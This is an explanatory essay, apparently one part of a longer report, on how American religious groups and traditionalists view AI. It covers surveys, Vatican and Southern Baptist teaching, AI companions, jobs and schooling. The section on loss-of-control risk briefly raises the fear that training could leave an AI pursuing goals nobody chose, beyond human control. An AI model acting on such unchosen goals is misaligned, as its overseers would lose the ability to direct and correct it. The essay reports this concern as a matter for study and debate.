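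Surveys with random samples suggest that Barna's figures on trust are too high. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of Americans told Pew in June 2025 that they wanted AI to play no part in advising people on religious faith. The American Bible Society, which promotes Bible reading, surveyed 2,649 adults in January 2026 through a panel run by NORC. K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026) reports that only 14 per cent agreed that AI could help them understand the Bible. It would be strange if twice as many people thought AI could match a pastor. Barna filled quotas online instead of drawing a random sample, and people who readily answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology.

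Religious Americans seem to have become more hopeful about AI since 2024. In January of that year, the American Bible Society found that practising Christians and people who engage closely with scripture were "even more concerned about AI than the general public", according to its chief program officer, quoted in Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. People less involved in religion were more optimistic. By January 2026, those most engaged with scripture were more optimistic about the benefits of using AI than everyone else, and 32 per cent of them used it at least monthly for insight into the Bible. They may be just as worried as before, since Barna's respondents were both hopeful and worried. Still, the 2024 survey is outdated as evidence that believers are AI's sceptics.

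### Pastors and their congregations

Pastors differ more from practising Christians in their views of AI than practising Christians do from the general public. They are 15 points more likely than practising Christians to call AI a threat and 25 points more likely to call it biased (79 against 54 per cent). Only 12 per cent would trust it with their spiritual growth, a quarter of the share among practising Christians. Barna's margin of error of 2.8 points for the pastors looks too small, since even a random sample of 442 people would have one of about 4.7 points at the 95 per cent confidence level. But most of these gaps are far wider than that.

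Fear for their jobs is a poor explanation for pastors' wariness of AI, since they were less likely than practising Christians to worry about AI replacing spiritual leaders (63 against 72 per cent). Their training may matter more. Barna asked what AI should do when a biblical passage has several established interpretations. Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that 60 per cent of pastors wanted it to explain the main interpretations without choosing one, compared with 26 per cent of practising Christians. Another 26 per cent of practising Christians wanted AI to identify the best or correct reading, but only 10 per cent of pastors did.

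Churches have split over such passages. Baptists and Methodists, for example, disagree about whether to baptise infants, and a chatbot that told their members which view was right would be siding with one denomination against the other. Pastors know this from preparing sermons, and Copeland points out that they are used to checking a reading against several commentaries before teaching it.

But only 5 per cent of pastors said AI should refuse to answer questions about disputed passages, according to Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*. The Washington Times reports that half of the pastors in Barna's survey used AI to come up with ideas, and 24 per cent used it to write or edit sermons, twice the share in 2024. Only 10 per cent use AI regularly, however, according to a Lifeway survey of Protestant pastors described in Christianity Today (2026).

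Clergy's wariness about AI may not reach their congregations. A third of practising Christians want their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12 per cent of pastors feel ready to give it. Clergy are trusted figures who could shape opinion on an unfamiliar subject. If few of them speak about AI, their congregations will take their views from others, including politicians.

### Religion or party?

Because religion and party overlap, comparing believers with non-believers also partly compares Republicans with Democrats. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) made the best attempt to separate the two in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, for which they surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how religious they were and how concerned they were about each of eight possible developments, including AI-made election fakes, robots that recommend cancer treatment, and kindergarten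 children who prefer furry robot teachers to human company.

The researchers then used regression, which estimates how concern varies with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. With party, education, income, race and sex held constant, each extra step on the religiosity scale was associated with 0.08 points more concern. The scale has six steps from "not at all" to "very" religious, so the most religious people scored about half a point higher than the least religious (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). For comparison, women scored 0.27 points higher than men. Being a Republican or a Democrat made no measurable difference.

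Religious people were slightly more concerned about AI, and their political party doesn't explain the difference. But they were no more opposed to developing AI further, and no more likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits. Their extra concern seems to be about particular uses of AI rather than AI in general.

Half a point may understate or overstate the real difference. The researchers also held constant people's trust in science and their caution about new technology. If religion makes people more cautious in general, and caution makes them worry about AI, the 0.08 excludes that part of religion's effect. Age isn't among the characteristics in the published results, although older Americans tend to be more religious. The sample matched the census on several traits but wasn't random. The list of concerns included conscious robots but not human extinction, so the study provides little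 evidence about views of loss-of-control risk. The data are from May 2024, before the parties switched positions on AI and before the most Bible-minded Americans became more favorable toward it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) examined how people would want governments to treat AI that has an inner life and can feel. Among the public, people who were more religious were more supportive of regulating such systems now and of banning them, while more religious AI researchers were more supportive of governments encouraging them. The analysis controlled for age, sex, left–right politics and use of AI, but not for education. Someone who believes that God made only human beings in his image has a reason to object to a machine with feelings, but the study didn't test whether that was the motive.

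No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have separated religion from party, age and education together. Comparing Black and white Protestants would help separate religion from party, because Black Protestants mostly vote Democratic. Lifeway, which comes closest to this test, found that African American churchgoers were more interested than white ones in hearing a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI (51 against 39 per cent). On concern about AI's influence on Christianity, it listed significant differences by region, education, denomination and belief, but none by ethnicity. This suggests that party may matter little to that concern, though a sample of 1,200 could easily miss a moderate difference between Black and white churchgoers.

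There is even less evidence about other groups. Barna's reports on AI don't give separate results for Catholics, Jews or Muslims, and Lifeway interviewed only Protestants. Catholics make up about a fifth of American adults, so Barna's sample probably contained some 300 of them, enough for a rough estimate. Jews are about 2 per cent of adults and Muslims about 1 per cent, so the sample probably contained only around 30 Jews and 15 Muslims, and a pollster would have to recruit many more to estimate their views. Barna mainly uses people with no faith as a contrast to Christians. They were the least likely to see both high opportunity and high risk in AI, but that doesn't show how many of them simply fear it.

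### Two theories from psychology

Two papers from August 2023 offered reasons why faith and AI might affect each other, and they pull in different directions.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) argues that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as when they are ill or short of money, and rely on it less once machines seem able to solve such problems. Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, religiosity fell by about 3 per cent per decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare. The result held after the researchers allowed for wealth, electricity and mobile phones.

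Jackson and colleagues also followed 69,021 New Zealanders over 11 years, using the importance of programming in a person's job as a stand-in for contact with AI. For people one standard deviation above average on this measure, the odds of believing in God were 45 per cent lower, but programmers may have been less religious before they chose the work. When the researchers tracked changes within individuals, using 5,542 long-term participants, the odds fell by only about 2 per cent. A smaller study covered 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian company that was introducing AI. Those with more exposure to it later reported less religiosity, even after allowing for how religious they had been at the start, but the study lasted only three weeks.

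Finally, the researchers had 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences and say how each affected their religious conviction. Those who read about AI reported less conviction, and this effect was concentrated among religious participants. The experiment measured only an immediate reaction to a few paragraphs, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

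If the theory is right, the 73 per cent of practising Christians who worry about people losing their faith have reason to. The theory fits less easily with Barna's finding that practising Christians use AI more often than other Americans. But robots and programming jobs are very different from a chatbot that people can ask about the Bible, and most of the data predate ChatGPT.

The other theory is about trust. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants in total. When participants had God in mind, they became more willing to take advice from AI instead of a human on choices ranging from food to mutual funds and dental treatment. They suggested this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes.

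The effect did not hold up when other researchers tested it. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments and concluded that the evidence was "less compelling than the original paper purported". *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, gives correlations of 0.00 to 0.03, practically nothing, for four of the five. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) raised the questions of whether participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. Those conditions might matter, but an effect that disappears so easily can't explain much about how believers see AI.

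Findings on students are also mixed. Palm and colleagues cite Polish research in which strongly religious students were more likely to fear AI. But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covered Poland and the United Kingdom, found that more religious students trusted AI more. Both could be true of the same students, since people can trust AI to answer their own questions and still fear its effects on others.

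## What do churches and other religious bodies say about AI?

Church leaders who have issued official statements on AI mostly welcome it as a tool and insist that humans stay responsible for what it does. They argue from the teaching that God made people in his image, and they reach fairly firm conclusions about chatbots that pose as friends, medical treatment and weapons. They have written much less about the risk of humans losing control of AI, and their views on it differ.

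### The encyclical and the texts behind it

The highest-ranking Catholic statement on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. An encyclical is a papal teaching letter, and few papal documents carry more authority. The Vatican's release notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of the encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and it was released on 25 May.

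Pope Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* in 1891 about the condition of industrial workers. He defended private property against the socialists but also argued that employers owe workers a living wage, that workers may form associations, and that the state should step in when the poor cannot protect themselves. Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and political life, grew out of that letter. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of the letter, and he described AI as part of another industrial revolution. The signing date reflects the same comparison, which places AI among questions of wages and power, where Catholic teaching has accepted a role for the state since the nineteenth century.

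The Vatican had already explained its thinking on AI at length under Pope Francis, in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note of 117 paragraphs. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it, and Francis approved it that January. Commonweal, a magazine run by lay Catholics, says the title echoes *Rerum Novarum* and points out that press coverage concentrated on regulation, although much of the note is about what a human being is. A note ranks below an encyclical, and this one dates from an earlier papacy, so it is not a reliable guide to every position in *Magnifica Humanitas*. But it is the teaching on AI that Leo inherited, and it derives demands on governments and companies from an account of human nature.

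### The Vatican's argument of 2025

The Vatican argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and that people shouldn't mistake it for an artificial form of the same thing. Engineers usually call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that such tests measure only the performance of certain intellectual tasks, while human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It says people grasp some truths directly and reason their way to others, and learn to do both through their bodies, relationships and experiences. An illness or a reconciliation, in this view, can teach someone what no device working solely with data could learn.

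Some of these claims can be tested. The Vatican holds that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and a better machine might prove that wrong. But a footnote adds that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would still only be performing functions. No test could refute this, because tests measure functions. Technical progress therefore can't disprove the doctrine, but readers who think that a human mind is itself a set of functions will find no new reason in it to change their minds.

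The Vatican holds that a person's dignity comes from being made in the image of God and stays intact when abilities fail. If people's worth depended on what they could do, those who can do least would be worth least, and the Vatican gives the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering. On this reasoning, the habit of ranking people and machines on one scale of performance is dangerous even if no AI ever malfunctions.

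The Vatican bases its view of responsibility on the same account of the person. It holds that only human beings can be to blame, because only they can choose freely, listen to conscience and accept the consequences. It concludes that human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that someone must be accountable at every stage. People who act on an AI's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it. The Vatican also says the technology is not neutral, since it reflects the outlook of the people who develop, own, use and regulate it.

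The note then applies these principles to particular harms. On truth, it treats fakes that people make on purpose as worse than false content that AI generates by accident. The Vatican worries more that once people doubt everything they see and hear, groups will settle on their own versions of the facts, and the trust that holds a society together will break down. It wants careful regulation and asks anyone who shares AI-generated material to check it first.

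The note comes closest to *Rerum Novarum* when it discusses work. AI could take over dull tasks, but the Vatican observes that it often forces workers to keep pace with machines, takes away their skills and puts them under automated surveillance. As AI becomes more powerful, human labour could lose all its economic value. The Vatican regards work as a way for people to grow and to take part in society, so it would not be satisfied with the solution an economist might propose, which is to tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. It wants AI to assist human judgement instead of replacing it, and it asks the international community to give jobs and fair wages a high priority.

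The Vatican also objects that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI and might use them to steer public opinion for their own benefit. It fears that most of the economic gains will go to these companies rather than to the many businesses that use their products. Francis called the underlying mistake the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems.

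The Vatican is bluntest about weapons. Remote-controlled warfare has already made killing feel more distant, and the Vatican argues that autonomous weapons undermine the principle that war must be a last resort, because they make war easier to start. It repeats Francis's call to ban the use of weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

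The Vatican asks governments for rules that hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI, with safeguards for transparency and privacy, and for regulators who keep surveillance within limits. It asks developers for systems that are secure, transparent and able to cope with inconsistencies. It divides these tasks by the principle of subsidiarity, which means larger bodies shouldn't take over what smaller ones, such as families or local governments, can do well. The note doesn't specify which level of government should regulate AI, and it endorses no particular law.

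### Evangelicals and Southern Baptists

American evangelicals published principles on AI in April 2019, well before most people had used a chatbot. Christianity Today (2019) reported that *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* was launched in Washington with about 65 initial endorsers, including theologians such as Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Another was J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which led the effort, later counted more than 70 signers and called the document the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The signers wanted churches to engage with AI before it had changed their communities. They held that soldiers and governments can't pass moral blame in war to a machine, and that only humans have the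 authority to govern.

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, delegates from local churches adopted a resolution on AI at the Southern Baptists' annual meeting in New Orleans. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) described it as probably the first statement on the ethics of AI from a major denomination.

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* begins, like the Vatican's note, by describing human abilities as a gift from God. It then turns to the Fall, the doctrine that human sin has damaged all of creation. Delegates concluded that this damage extends to technology, so something that comes from God may still become "dangerous and dehumanizing" in use. They declared that people have value because they bear God's image, not because of what they contribute to society. They complained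 that developers often pursue profit and efficiency in ways that gravely harm human dignity, and they asked civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care.

The request for regulation is notable because it comes from a largely evangelical, and so mostly Republican, denomination. But "regulate" is one of four verbs in the request, which is addressed to companies as well as governments. Senators could quote the resolution to support either banning AI companions for minors or letting parents decide.

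A resolution also has limited authority. Richard Land, who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, explained in The Christian Post (2023) that resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist, though they are a serious indication of the denomination's consensus at the time. Messengers approved this one overwhelmingly, but many church members may never have heard of it, since so few pastors feel ready to give guidance on AI.

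### Latter-day Saints, Jews and Muslims

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles in March 2024 that mainly govern its own use of AI, whereas the Vatican's advice is meant for the world. The church's leaders promised that AI would support the connection between God and his children without replacing it, and they committed to transparency, privacy and accountability.

Jewish scholars have tended to approach AI through religious law. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodox and Reform, approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines. Nevins asked, among other things, who is liable when such a machine does harm. This is a narrower inquiry than a declaration about human dignity, but a court or legislature could use the answer more directly.

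Some Jewish and Muslim leaders have also joined a Catholic initiative. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum signed in January 2023. The Rome Call asks for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Muslims usually base human dignity on the Quran's teaching that God honoured the children of Adam and made people stewards of the earth, rather than on the idea that people are made in God's image. The six principles don't depend on either doctrine, so Muslim leaders could sign them, but this also means they differ little from what a secular technology company might publish.

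### The image-of-God argument

Catholics and Southern Baptists share an argument that fits into five lines:

1. God made human beings, and no machine, in his image.
2. Human dignity comes from bearing that image, and not from ability or usefulness.
3. So a machine can't gain human dignity by becoming more capable, and a person can't lose it by falling behind a machine.
4. It is wrong to treat someone who has this dignity as a mere object, or to leave decisions about that person's life to something that can't answer for them.
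5. So human beings must keep those decisions for themselves, and they must not pass machines off as persons.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The rules about AI come from the fourth line, a moral premise that people can hold without believing in God. The Vatican treats human rights as something believers and nonbelievers can agree on, which helps explain the GUARD Act's mixed support.

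Christians have never fully agreed on what it means to be made in the image of God. Augustine, whom the Vatican cites, thought it meant having reason, which raises people above the animals. If he was right, a machine that reasons well seems to rival humans, and the Church has to explain why it isn't really reasoning. That may be why so much of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is about intelligence, the body and empathy. The Southern Baptist Convention instead rejected the idea that being human depends on capacities and called it a status that God grants. It could then accept without alarm that AI will "even surpass human ability in particular ways".

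The Baptist version is easier to defend as machines improve. But the Vatican's version is more useful for thinking about chatbots that act as friends, because friendship depends on the capacities it describes, such as listening and sharing in another person's pain. The Vatican also insists that people who can't use their reason keep their full dignity, which guards against the danger that its focus on capacities would exclude them.

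### Which rules follow?

Critics can fairly object that appeals to dignity don't settle any particular rule. In June 2026, Southern Baptist messengers in Orlando reaffirmed the sanctity of life in a resolution on assisted suicide, on the ground that "every human being bears the image of God", Bible Gateway reported. That premise leads fairly directly to a conclusion about assisted suicide, because the question is whether to end a life. Applying it to AI usually takes more steps, and people who agree about dignity can disagree about the facts at every step.

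The table applies this test to the Vatican's note, the more specific of the two texts.

| Subject | What the Vatican asks for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Nobody should misrepresent AI as a person | Whether to ban companions for minors or let parents decide |
| Medical treatment | A human being must always make the decision | How closely a doctor must check an AI's advice |
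| Weapons | No machine may choose to kill | How much human control is enough |
| Jobs | Replacing workers must not be the goal | Which jobs to protect, and how |
| Surveillance | Nobody may use AI to exploit people or restrict their freedom | Which police uses are legitimate |
| Loss-of-control risk | The danger deserves serious attention | Whether to slow or halt development |

In the middle column, dignity is a limit on what people may do. It would rule out a weapon that picks its own targets and a hospital that lets software decide whom to treat, whatever their advantages. Lawmakers still have to choose among the many policies that respect the limit.

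The Vatican argues that AI companions can't feel empathy, however well they imitate it, because emotion involves the body and a person's relation to their own life. It warns that children who grow up talking to chatbots may come to treat people in the same transactional way. This reasoning directly supports requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines. It supports an age limit only if one also assumes, for instance, that children will forget what the label told them. Even then, it doesn't settle whether the GUARD Act's ban is better than the family accounts in the Cruz–Schatz bill. A ban for everyone would go further than the Vatican, which approves of AI that helps people form genuine connections with each other.

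The case is harder when an adult knows that a companion is a machine and wants it anyway, because nobody has deceived them. The Vatican's remaining objection is that people who put technology in the place of God and their neighbours exchange real relationships for "a lifeless image". Many people who accept this serious religious warning would not want the state to enforce it.

If an AI chose treatments better than doctors did, more patients would die under the rule that doctors must make medical decisions, and those patients bear God's image too. Defenders of the rule can answer that it forbids doctors from handing the decision to an AI but lets them take its advice, and the Vatican does see great promise in AI for diagnosis. But a doctor who approves every recommendation adds little to the decision, and one who often overrules a more accurate AI will harm patients. The Vatican warns against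 relying too heavily on AI but doesn't say how much reliance is acceptable. Armies face the same problem when a soldier has two seconds to approve a target.

The note also makes a stronger claim about jobs than its premises support. It doesn't follow from human dignity that people should keep doing work that machines could do, particularly when the work is dangerous or degrading. The Vatican also needs to show that work is essential to a full life, which is easier to believe of nursing or carpentry than of moderating violent videos.

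### Loss-of-control risk

The image-of-God argument gives believers a strong reason to care about human extinction, but it doesn't help them estimate how likely extinction is. It may even mislead them, because someone taught that machines can't truly think might conclude that they can't be very dangerous, although a machine can do harm without a soul.

The Vatican avoids that mistake. It acknowledges that as AI learns more independently, people's ability to keep it serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". It also mentions researchers who fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and says the danger "demands serious attention". But it raises this fear in its discussion of weapons, and in the next paragraph it calls misuse by people with bad intentions the more immediate and pressing concern. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll ranked the two dangers the same way.

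The Vatican holds in the note that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Many AI safety researchers fear that training may instead leave an AI with goals nobody chose. On the Vatican's view, the main task is to make sure that the people who assign the goals are honest and accountable. But if the researchers are right, well-meaning people could still lose control, and the Vatican's emphasis on human responsibility would come too late to help. The Vatican also asks how to ensure that AI is "ordered for the good of people and not against them", but it doesn't propose a technical or legal answer.

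The Southern Baptist Convention ended its resolution with a statement of faith that God will bring the world to its end in his own time and that no technology can usurp his power. The convention did not say that AI can't wipe out humanity, though some believers may take the statement as an assurance of that. Christians who trust in God's control of history have lived through plagues and wars, and the doctrine is compatible with a disaster that kills a great many people without ending the world. The convention also asked leaders in the resolution to act with the utmost care, which would make little sense if nothing could go badly wrong.

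Other evangelicals have addressed the danger more directly. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to the White House, sent President Trump an open letter about AI. They supported rapidly developing tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Many in the AI safety camp draw a similar distinction. However, Moore and Rodriguez wrote as individual leaders, and no denomination had voted on their position.

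### The Christian case for building AI

Religion also offers reasons to welcome invention, most of them found in the churches' own texts. In Genesis, God puts people in a garden to "till" it as well as to "keep" it. The Vatican describes science and technology as collaboration with God in perfecting creation, and calls technological progress part of God's plan. A Christian who wants faster development can also cite the commandment to love one's neighbour, and argue that if AI could bring a cure forward by five years, delay would let people die who might have been saved. Gloo's executives make a more modest version of this argument.

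The churches accept the premise about invention but deny that it applies to every invention. The Vatican replies that some technical advances are not human progress, and that the means matter as much as the ends. The Southern Baptists' doctrine of the Fall leads to a similar answer, since people prone to greed and pride will build those faults into their tools. Neither reply refutes the argument about the cure. If a system would save lives and threatens nobody's dignity, the churches' own principles favour building it, and the dispute is then about how safe it is.

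The Vatican also warns against idolatry, the worship of something people have made. It argues that AI is more tempting than a statue because AI can answer, or at least seem to. This warning applies to anyone who expects AI to provide meaning or salvation, but hardly to an engineer who only wants a better cancer test.

Peter Thiel, the technology investor and a Christian, has used religion to argue against those who want to restrain AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he argued that fear of catastrophe, including fear of AI, could lead people to accept a world government in the name of safety. He linked that government to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. The political part of his argument doesn't depend on the prophecy, because governments that tried to stop dangerous AI everywhere would need wide powers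 of inspection, which they could abuse.

Catholic teaching responds to Thiel's fear of concentrated power with the principle of subsidiarity, which opposes unnecessary concentrations of power in governments. The Vatican wants families, companies, nations and international bodies each to act at their own level. States have also signed treaties on chemical weapons without creating a world government. Thiel's fear applies to the companies that build AI as well, and the Vatican had already written about that danger.

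## Why do traditionalists see AI as a threat to family and civilisation?

Traditionalists fear AI because it could do, or imitate, what family members have always done for one another. They expect people who no longer need a spouse's company or a parent's advice to drift apart, and society to decay as a result. Most of them share the churches' teaching on human dignity, but they add causal claims that surveys and economic data can test. So far the evidence is limited, and much of it comes from institutes that campaign for the family.

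### Two views of the human person

John Ehrett explains the philosophy behind these fears in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (The New Atlantis, summer 2026). He borrows the term "constrained vision" from the economist Thomas Sowell. On this view, a human being has a finite body and life, is born into a particular family, and grows up in a place with its own laws and traditions. These limits show what technology is for. People can use planes to spy on others or dust crops, and laws and customs can steer them towards the better use.

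Ehrett thinks Silicon Valley instead treats limits as problems to solve. AI makes the conflict hard to ignore because it weakens people's reasons for accepting the limits that shape them. Someone who can get the world's information on demand has less reason to listen to an elder, and someone whose software can paint or write has less reason to learn how. Ehrett does not object to AI that cures cancer, and he would like to live long enough to see a great-grandson walk.

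That hope raises the question of which limits matter. *A Future for the Family*, a statement that a group of conservatives published in First Things in January 2025, favours treating chronic disease but opposes "radical life extension". If doctors cured cancer, heart disease and dementia one after another, people might live to 120 without anyone having set out to extend life radically.

Sowell's idea also gives conservatives a reason to doubt regulation. He used it to argue that no one knows enough to plan a society, which is a reason to trust markets as well as traditions. A conservative can therefore agree with Ehrett about human limits and still doubt that legislators, who have the same limits, can steer AI.

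### "A Future for the Family"

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and four others wrote the January 2025 statement, and 28 more people signed it. The signatories included Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation; Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah; and Albert Mohler, a Southern Baptist theologian. They warned that new technology threatens to make the family "functionally and biologically unnecessary". In their ten principles, they oppose particular products and practices, such as surrogacy and smartphones in childhood, and call for technology that gives households more to do, through home production, flexible work and a right to repair one's own machines.

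The statement names AI only once, listing "AI sexual companions" among threats to human sexuality, and doesn't mention loss-of-control risk. It presents AI as the latest in a long series of inventions that have weakened the family. *Technology for the American Family* (Askonas and Toscano, 2025) traces that history. Before the late eighteenth century, households made much of their own cloth, candles and food, so husbands, wives and children depended on each other's work. Factories moved that work out of the home. Cars and home appliances later made people less dependent on their children and neighbours.

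Askonas and Toscano point out that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Norway and China all have trouble with marriage and birth rates despite their different cultures and economies. They conclude that technology must be the common cause. But people in these countries also spend longer in school and are more likely to live in cities than they used to. Askonas and Toscano could reply that technology brought those changes too, but then "technology" covers nearly everything modern, and the comparison gives little evidence about what AI in particular will do.

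The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) went further in its 2025 advice to the White House, *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which holds that any technological programme that undermines the family "is opposed to human flourishing". It asked for a presidential council on technology and the family, and for officials to assess how AI policies would affect families. Such assessments could be useful, but this principle settles in advance how to weigh harm to the family against other benefits. An AI system that saved lives but kept some parents at work longer would seem to fail the test, regardless of how many lives it saved or how few parents it affected.

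### Companions in place of courtship

An AI companion is always available and needs nothing in return. Traditionalists argue that people who get used to one will lose patience with friends and partners, and will date and marry less. Their main evidence is a survey in *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, including Toscano, 2026), which the IFS published with the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University.

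In a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15 per cent said they often chatted with an AI that acted as a committed romantic partner, and another 34 per cent had tried it. Of the regular users, 30 per cent said their human partner knew nothing about it. Regular use was associated with less stable relationships and poorer communication between partners.

The researchers acknowledge that their findings don't show whether people in unhappy relationships turn to chatbots or chatbots make people unhappy with their partners. They also questioned people only once, so they know how stable respondents felt their relationships were, but not who later separated. Because everyone surveyed already had a partner, the survey can't show whether companions keep single people from courting, which is the claim that matters most for marriage rates. Married people were the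 most likely to use companions (17 per cent, compared with 13 per cent of those dating), so companions may have more to do with strained marriages than with people who never marry.

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. The Institute for Family Studies (2024) found very few users in an earlier poll with YouGov. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), Pew Research Center asked adults of all ages about companionship in general. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future counted a much wider range of social uses in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Willoughby and colleagues also cite a Gallup survey of young adults.

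| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, 2024 | Adults under 40 | Having an AI friend | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | All adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gallup, cited by Willoughby and colleagues | Aged 18–28 | Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | Aged 18–30, with a partner | Often chatting with an AI romantic companion | 15% |
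| Imagining the Digital Future, May 2026 | Adults who use the internet | Social interactions with AI models | 27% |

The 15 per cent figure is probably too high. People aged 18 to 30 are about a fifth of American adults, so if 15 per cent of them were regular users, they alone would be 3 per cent of adults (0.2 × 15). That would leave almost no older users in Pew's 4 per cent, which includes occasional use. Part of the difference may be that some people don't think of sexual role-play as companionship.

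The sample also looks unusual. It came from an online panel, and 15 per cent of respondents called themselves completely or mostly homosexual, far more than surveys of young Americans usually find. The report's summary gives 68 per cent as the share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings to the AI than to real people, but its main text gives 88 per cent. Even so, Pew's lower figure would mean that some ten million adults use chatbots for company. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49 per cent of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them to cope with loneliness. That is an opinion about other people, however, and only a study that followed single people over several years could show whether AI companions make them less likely to marry.

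### Jobs that support a family

Askonas and Toscano make the fullest argument about work. They say that automation takes steady jobs from men without a degree, and that fewer couples then marry and raise children together because most women prefer a husband with a steady job. They cite a study by Grant Martsolf and Brad Wilcox, then unpublished, which found that working-class men with stable jobs that paid at least $60,000 a year and included health benefits were significantly more likely to have formed families than men without such jobs.

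A good job may help a man marry, but a married man may also look harder for a good job and stay in it longer. Askonas and Toscano admit that researchers haven't settled which causes which. They still predict that firing large numbers of truck drivers within a few years "would destroy millions of families". Martsolf and Wilcox's comparison can't support that prediction, because it is between men in good jobs and men in worse ones and doesn't follow anyone who lost a job. A married couple may well stay together when the husband is laid off.

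AI also threatens other workers, including those in call centres. Ehrett recalls a Silicon Valley investor who promised that AI would bring a flood of new small businesses. When Ehrett asked what kind, the investor said AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett then imagines a single mother of three who loses her call-centre job and needs work at once to feed her children. This account of how AI could cause harm is more convincing than the one about marriage, because it assumes only that parents need an income.

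Like the Vatican, traditionalists don't think money can make up for lost work. Ehrett argues that people crave work by nature and can't simply switch to leisure at public expense. In *Technology and the Human Person*, Heritage Foundation Backgrounder 3966, Swanson and Richards (2026) call a future without work "almost certainly" dystopian. People who have lost jobs are often unhappy, but their experience is a poor guide to a society in which hardly anyone has a job, because they have usually also lost income and standing while those around them still work.

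Traditionalists' proposals on automation are milder than their warnings. Askonas and Toscano want to slow automation, not stop it. They revive the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's idea of taxing the new industry at a rate that falls each year, which gives workers time to adjust. They would also pay for retraining and new small businesses in the places that lose most.

### Schooling and judgement

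Swanson and Richards think AI could be the best educational tool ever created, but that it could also destroy education as we know it. They argue that a child who never writes an essay or learns the multiplication tables won't have the knowledge to use AI well. In Hungarian Conservative's *Embodiment, AI, and the Human Question* (2025), Jared Hayden of the IFS similarly says that writing clarifies his thoughts, and that having a statistical model string words together doesn't.

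The Washington Stand, a news site run by the Family Research Council, treats AI in childhood as a threat to parents' authority. Parents could switch off a television, but AI is built into the devices children carry and answers them at any hour, more patiently than a person could. The site cites RAND Corporation research in which the share of students using AI for schoolwork rose from 48 to 62 per cent in seven months of 2025. Most students also acknowledged that it did some harm. The research is solid evidence that AI use spread quickly, but students' opinions about harm can't replace a test of what they have learned.

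A more fundamental fear concerns moral judgement. Swanson and Richards worry that algorithms which constantly choose what children see will erode their "moral formation". This worry rests on the old idea that people acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire a craft. Askonas and Toscano illustrate the loss of a craft with a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett visited twice. In the 1970s its bakers knew the dough from long experience. More than two decades later, their successors ran the machines from a screen, never touched the dough, and knew almost nothing about bread.

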